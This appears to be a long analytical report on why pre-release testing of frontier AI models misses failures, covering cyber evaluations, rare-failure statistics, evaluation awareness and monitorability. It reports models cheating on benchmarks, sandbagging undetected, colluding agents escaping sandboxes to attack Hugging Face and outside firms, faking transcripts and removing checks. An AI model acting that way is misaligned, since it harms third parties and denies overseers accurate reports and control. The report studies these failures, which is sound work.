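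AISI's results support Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos Preview only to partners for defensive work, although Anthropic had also run its own tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks and about as good as Mythos Preview, or slightly worse, at a full attack. OpenAI still released it, within weeks of Anthropic's decision. A capability test can't show which company was right, because that also depends on how well each company's safeguards work and how much defenders gain from access. But under the company-level approach, two models with similar results can reach very different numbers of people.

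By December, The Last Ones looked easy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes it as a small, weakly defended network. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company with much stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

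AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, some standard protections were off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

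AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published the results about two weeks after the model went on sale. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says it released the model with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and requires extra vetting for wider access. The Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their risks at once. So a test can be useful even when it does not delay a release, because it warns the people who will have to defend themselves, but the warning would have helped them more before the model went on sale.

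### What Meta fixed in Muse

Muse is a personal agent that works with access to users' accounts, which they grant. Meta released it in September 2026, after the delay of several months that Zuckerberg later held up as an example. Most of what is known about specific faults comes from leaks.

UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch* relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which had seen internal Meta messages and security documents. A few weeks before launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws in the barrier that separates each user's copy of Muse from the rest of Meta's systems. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach confidential company databases. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

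This is a real and potentially large catch, but it doesn't fully match Zuckerberg's account. The engineers found these flaws near the end of the delay, so the flaws can't be why it began. A source at Meta also told 404 Media that the security teams had to make repairs without moving the launch date, and that the repairs were hasty and poorly thought out. One unhappy employee may be wrong about the quality of the repairs, but outside researchers found more security problems after the launch.

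Staff found problems too. In November, Lebanon24's *رسائل وأرصدة مصرفية لا تخص أصحابها.. خلل يلاحق ميوز التابع لـميتا* described internal posts in which Meta employees said that Muse had shown them purchases they had not made and bank balances that were not theirs. In one case, balances at two financial institutions appeared in a conversation about the weather and tides. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she said she had never let Muse read other apps. Meta replied that employees use different versions from the public and that such testing exists to find problems. That is a fair answer if the faults stayed in the staff versions, but by then the public version had been downloaded more than ten million times.

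### Faults found after release

Testing sometimes finds flaws only after a product is released. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws, which its staff at first thought harmless. After more work, they combined the flaws with another attack that, about half the time, let them take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. Outside experts helped here because they kept working on the flaws despite their first impression.

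Testing before release missed a plainer problem in Meta's Muse Image, a picture generator separate from the Muse agent. The National's *Meta forced to pull Muse AI image tool amid backlash over privacy* (2026) reports that Meta withdrew it in July, three days after launch. Users had noticed, and the public objected, that other people could make images from public Instagram pictures unless the account owner found a setting to prevent it. Meta had chosen that default, so it didn't need a sophisticated test to see the problem.

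Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify. Its suspension for about 18 days after launch would be a late catch if a safety test had prompted it. Without evidence of that, the episode can't count for or against testing.

### How far to trust the record

Companies supply most of this evidence about themselves. Only OpenAI has described why GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and the best account of Muse's flaws came from someone at Meta who talked to reporters. Even outside testers may not be free to publish what they like. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve, though the requirement doesn't show that it changed the findings. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra deserves more weight because government researchers put their names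 to it and it is harsher than anything OpenAI had published about the model.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. A company has a reason to announce that it withheld a model, because doing so makes it look responsible. It has much less reason to announce that its tests missed something, and it may not know. Misses become public mainly when users, reporters or outside researchers find them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. That is mildly reassuring, but a test can find nothing either because the model is safe or because the test is too weak. Nobody can work out what share of faults testing catches, because there is no count of the ones it missed.

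Nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused a disaster or only minor problems for programmers. GPT-6 Astra is in use, but with the filters that AISI turned off when testing it, so a year without a disaster wouldn't prove AISI's warning wrong. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty about GPT-6.1 by publishing its failure rates beside those of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and by letting AISI run the same simulation on all three.

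## What can good testing still miss?

A model can pass every test that a careful company sets and still fail in use. The simplest reason is that customers may give it many millions of tasks a day, while the company may have tried it on only thousands before release. A failure too rare to show up in the tests can then happen every day.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fixed share *p* of tasks, and that each result is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one task is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures wants to know how high *p* could plausibly be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of *p* at which

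(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail on up to 3 in every 10,000 tasks. If customers give it 100 million tasks a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million trials without a failure, as many tasks as its customers set in three days.

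The rule also shows why readers of published results need the number of runs as well as the percentage. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Zero failures in 30 runs would still allow a failure rate of about 10%, while zero in 3,000 runs would lower the limit to 0.1%.

The rule assumes that test results are independent and that the tests resemble real use, and both assumptions favor the tester. Results are often not independent. AISI, for example, ran each of its Astra scenarios five times, but testers learn less about new situations from repeating a scenario than from adding a different one. The tests may also not resemble real use. If a model answers ten thousand chemistry questions safely, testers still can't use that result to set an upper limit on how often it will delete somebody's files.

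### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's replies to the same prompt vary. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times may draw a harmful reply on the hundredth try, so every prompt has some probability of producing one. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

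Much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern among them. They convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and calculate *S*, the share of prompts that score above any given value. Among the highest scores, log *S* falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where *S* equals 1/*n*. The score at that point is the one to expect from the worst of *n* prompts, even when *n* is far larger than the number of prompts tested.

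Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer in 86% of cases. This is good enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a tenfold error is large when the harm is serious. Across their wider experiments, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 10,000 trials to 100 million tasks is a ten-thousandfold increase. The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

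Later researchers have deliberately tried to make rare failures common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to build an unsafe version of a model, sample its replies, and then give each harmful reply less weight according to how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needs fewer samples, but its estimates can be badly wrong if the unsafe version seldom shows some of the original model's failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate sampling on half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure, which requires no second model.

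These tools can also be falsely reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one existing method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. All of these methods also measure only the failures that somebody has already thought to define.

OpenAI staff have worked on the other assumption, that tests resemble use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same replay method as OpenAI's coding test of Astra. A new model writes the next reply in real conversations between users and an older model. Counting the bad replies gives a forecast of how often the new model will produce them after release.

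Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. The worst forecast concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

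They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computer systems, which engineers can reduce. Very rare failures are a harder problem. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that are too easy

A test also has to be hard enough to measure the model. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Once a model can finish most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on the model's limit.

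GPT-5.6 Sol showed how badly this can go. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon then depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
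|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best judgement available, but a trend is least reliable when a model's capabilities jump suddenly, which is when an independent measurement would matter most.

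Longer tasks and better protection against cheating would help, but longer tasks take people time to write and check, and models improve in the meantime. Whether the score is 11 hours or 270 currently depends on a scoring rule, and the two scores call for very different precautions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. To measure this ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google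 families scored highest in its family.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured the ability to recognize tests, not how often models do so unprompted during a task. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and found a larger gap between tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Their simulated conversations came much closer to the real ones on this measure, which is the best argument for testing with simulations.

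Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely on dangerous tasks in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. That result looks more worrying, but the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, but it still followed the instruction.

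A small experiment suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

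Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, apparently because they were trying to pass a different test. The test matched the real cases only roughly, but the study shows why a developer can't correct for awareness by lowering every good score a little.

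Anthropic's audits have the same gap. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the card has little or no information on which way those choices changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers learn that a large share of the evidence may be unrepresentative but not whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

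### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers can partly guard against misleading test behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. This depends on monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. Astra's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

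OpenAI also ran adversarial tests in which it pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra deliberately did badly on a capability test without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that testers had told the model to behave this way. Still, the result weakens the evidence from capability tests as well as alignment tests. A low score is normally good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it's weaker evidence if the model could underperform undetected.

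METR anticipated this problem in June, when it tested Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably catch worse. METR warned that it could worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Astra's cleaner record could therefore reflect either better alignment or better evasion. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle such a question, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

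Competition may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes the network's work through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. One company could keep its own models' reasoning readable, but that would not improve its rivals' tests.

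### The cost of testing with people

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help. Question-and-answer tests estimate this indirectly, and trials with real people are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in laboratory biology. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

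AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further, though, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

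The trial suggests that tests can also overstate danger. The models did well on written biology questions, yet their users struggled, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Perhaps novices don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. A company that relies on written tests may restrict a model that would have given novices little practical help.

But the result applies only to the people and models in the trial. Two newer models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. The laboratory work alone lasted twice as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the start of its release. No company could repeat such a trial for every new model at the present pace of releases.

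Companies run smaller exercises instead. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had 16 participants work on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This kind of exercise is quicker, but it relies on participants guessing how they would have done alone, whereas Hong and colleagues had a comparison group. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have meant it had.

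### Changes after the test

Even an accurate test applies only to the version of the model and the tools that were tested. Customers may later connect the model to software that its developer never tried. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models with easier interfaces or links to automated laboratories. The study by Williams and colleagues has the same limit, because conversations with an older model can't reveal failures that only a new tool makes possible.

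Developers also keep adjusting models and the instructions that guide them. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes in what people asked for, but it suggests that a rate measured before launch can go out of date even if the company never announces a new version. Further training can change a model much more, so the company has to repeat its tests afterwards.

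Many agents together can fail in ways that one agent would not. They can pass on a bad idea, divide up a harmful task, or treat one another's messages as permission. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face is an example. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, which violates the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. If a software update triggers the same fault in every copy, 30,000 failures could happen within minutes instead of over a day.

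Open-weight models are the hardest case for testing. Anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing requests, much as researchers studying rare failures make unsafe versions on purpose. The developer's safeguard tests then no longer apply. To decide soundly whether to release the weights, the developer would have to test the most dangerous version a skilled user could build, including with methods invented after release. If it guessed wrong, it could not withdraw the model.

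### How developers can allow for these limits

One answer is to release a model in stages. A small group of early users will give it real tasks, including some that no tester would have thought of. If it completes a million tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per million tasks, or at most 300 failures a day if the model does 100 million tasks daily. That limit is a hundred times lower than the one after 10,000 clean tests. It holds only if people notice failures and the early users resemble the later ones. The vetted security workers who got Astra first are not much like the general public.

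Monitoring a model in use covers its real tasks, so it doesn't depend on how closely tests resemble them. It can also detect changes that happen after testing. But it may detect a problem too late, and monitoring that relies on the model's reasoning becomes less useful as that reasoning gets harder to read. OpenAI has added AI auditors that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, they found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records without telling the user.

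A company can also leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI arguably did this when it treated Astra as Critical on mixed evidence. But the margin has to be wider than the likely error, and some errors are very large. The forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, was off by a factor of 21. A wide margin will also hold back some safe models, and a company with close rivals has a reason to keep the margin narrow.

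The most ambitious answer is to inspect the activity inside a model's network as it works. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. The actions alone could not have shown this. Researchers can also change the internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its ordinary results had therefore probably made it look safer than it was.

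Adjusting a model's internals could eventually allow a developer to test it as if it were not aware of the test. In one study, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internals until it behaved as it would with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it, but a developer with a new frontier model would not know this. Outside testers seldom get the access they would need to try the method.

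### Which limits more time would ease

A company with a few more months could run more trials, write longer tasks for tests like METR's, build more realistic simulations, and test again after each change to the model. With most of a year, it could repeat the biology trial using current models and more people. This work is expensive but needs no scientific breakthrough, and a company could do much of it by delaying its own release.

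More testing can only partly solve the problem of rare failures. More trials let a company rule out lower failure rates, and better sampling does so with fewer trials. But no company is likely to run 300 million clean trials, and the forecasting methods don't yet cover failures that nobody has defined or conditions that no test includes. Predicting how thousands of agents will behave together also needs research, because testing one agent for longer doesn't show how the group will behave.

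Evaluation awareness and poor monitorability are the problems that most need new science. If a model recognises a test, repeating the test only produces more doubtful evidence. Researchers need a dependable way to tell why a model behaved well, either by reading its internals or by keeping its reasoning readable as it becomes more capable. They have promising experiments but no method that a company could rely on to approve a release, and nobody knows whether finding one will take months or many years.

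## Can a model do harm before it is released?

The model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release check would have applied to it. An unreleased model can also speed up work on its successor, and a thief can copy it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on the prototype. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access.

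Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw they involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed came from this group. Some agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. On 8 July, one began leaving messages in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the messages and joined in.

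Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They shared their discoveries and divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

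Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack didn't help them cheat.

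Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One paused because it thought it should not harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents found 14 publicly visible sets of Hugging Face users' credentials and used them, along with previously unknown flaws, to get further in. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and got into the company's messaging platform. A Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. On the way, agents broke into an application that a customer was running at Modal, a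 cloud company, and used it to launch further attacks. A criminal with the agents' access could have done far more harm.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a reconstruction on Philipp Dubach's personal site. Three days later, it announced the breach and said it had told the police, but it still didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators eventually pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events.

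OpenAI learned of its part in the attack about a week after it ended, and only because agents had gone on to break into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July the agents gained full control of a group of computers in those systems. Some of the agents ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra and had found keys and code that earlier agents left behind. An alert that day led staff to the agents. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. The company had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

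It could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs, which OpenAI's own account sets out:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
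| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that the software service was under unauthorised control | They closed the known gaps, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Staff stopped the tests and investigated |

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. Later monitors may also have to work with falsified records. Agents researched how to fake their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale fakery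 in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. METR had so much material to read that it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and bad influence between agents. It also found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely. This is reassuring about the released product, but it also means that the same models were much more dangerous during testing, without those protections, than they would have been after release.

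### Tests that went wrong elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on 30 July. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

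The setup errors make these cases less alarming in one way, because the models did not have to get past a working barrier. But such errors are an ordinary risk for a company that runs many tests, and here they harmed three outside organisations.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, this time during training. A research model found a gap in the network restrictions and got limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It used that access to question a public chatbot. The consequences were trivial compared with July, but the escape happened even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening the isolation of its research systems. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

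These incidents complicate the case for more testing. To measure a model's full ability, developers weaken its safeguards and give it long, hard tasks. Both make accidents more likely, and developers do this when they know least about the model, so more thorough tests need better containment.

### Using an unreleased model at work

Internal deployment gives a model more freedom than a test does. OpenAI's staff can let a model use the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. A mistake there could damage the company, including the systems it uses to control later models.

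OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, describes a model trained to work for long periods. Limited internal use of the model exposed failures that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. In this case internal use served as a further round of testing, and employees rather than customers met the failures, but OpenAI had to take the risk of using the model to discover them.

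Rules have been slow to cover the period before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its process for assessing the most serious risks to models released outside the company. It covered internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model evading human oversight.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

An unreleased model's most consequential use may be building the next one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because Claude may have taken over the easiest parts or done them inefficiently.

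METR has since measured the speed of progress more directly. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that about 80% of it comes from using AI.

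Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration clearly from released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

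There are good reasons to treat the doubling with caution. The index favours tasks that a program can grade, and progress may be slower on vaguer work. The years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Readers can't check METR's strongest evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That seems a fair reason to keep them from rivals, but a government reviewer could see them without publishing them.

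Thomas Kwa of METR shows why output figures can mislead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could complete at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI also sped up the other work, that researchers now use code where they once did something else, or that some of the extra code is worth little. Kwa adds that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

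Even a real doubling does not prove that the feedback loop will sustain itself. Suppose each step in capability takes 20% more research than the last. If each step makes research 30% faster, the next step takes about 92% as long (1.2/1.3), and progress keeps accelerating. If each step makes research only 10% faster, the next takes about 109% as long (1.2/1.1), and progress slows down. METR has estimated how fast Anthropic is moving now, but nobody knows which of these cases the next few years will resemble.

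METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, having changed its mind several times about the possible bottlenecks. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should not be pursued until it is safe. METR likewise found that people still led the most important work at Anthropic, though it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

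The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That gives a short trend too much weight, but he also quotes a more careful concern from Ajeya Cotra of METR. From her reading of the report, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic crossed it through work inside the company, and a check at release would have detected this late.

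Faster AI progress could cause trouble even if every internal model behaved perfectly. If the pace doubles, safety researchers can study each level of capability only half as much before the next arrives, unless AI speeds up their work equally.

### Stolen models

A developer that never releases a model can still lose control of it if someone steals the weights. It would then have no more control over the copies than over those of an open-weight model. This risk begins as soon as a useful version exists, and a withheld model may especially tempt thieves if it is more capable than any model on sale.

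Even a perfectly aligned model can be copied and retrained to do harm, so the developer has to keep intruders out. The July attack showed that these intruders may include the developer's own agents. After the attack, OpenAI moved copies of the prototype from their original locations to restricted storage and tightened access to model weights more generally.

### Moving the check earlier

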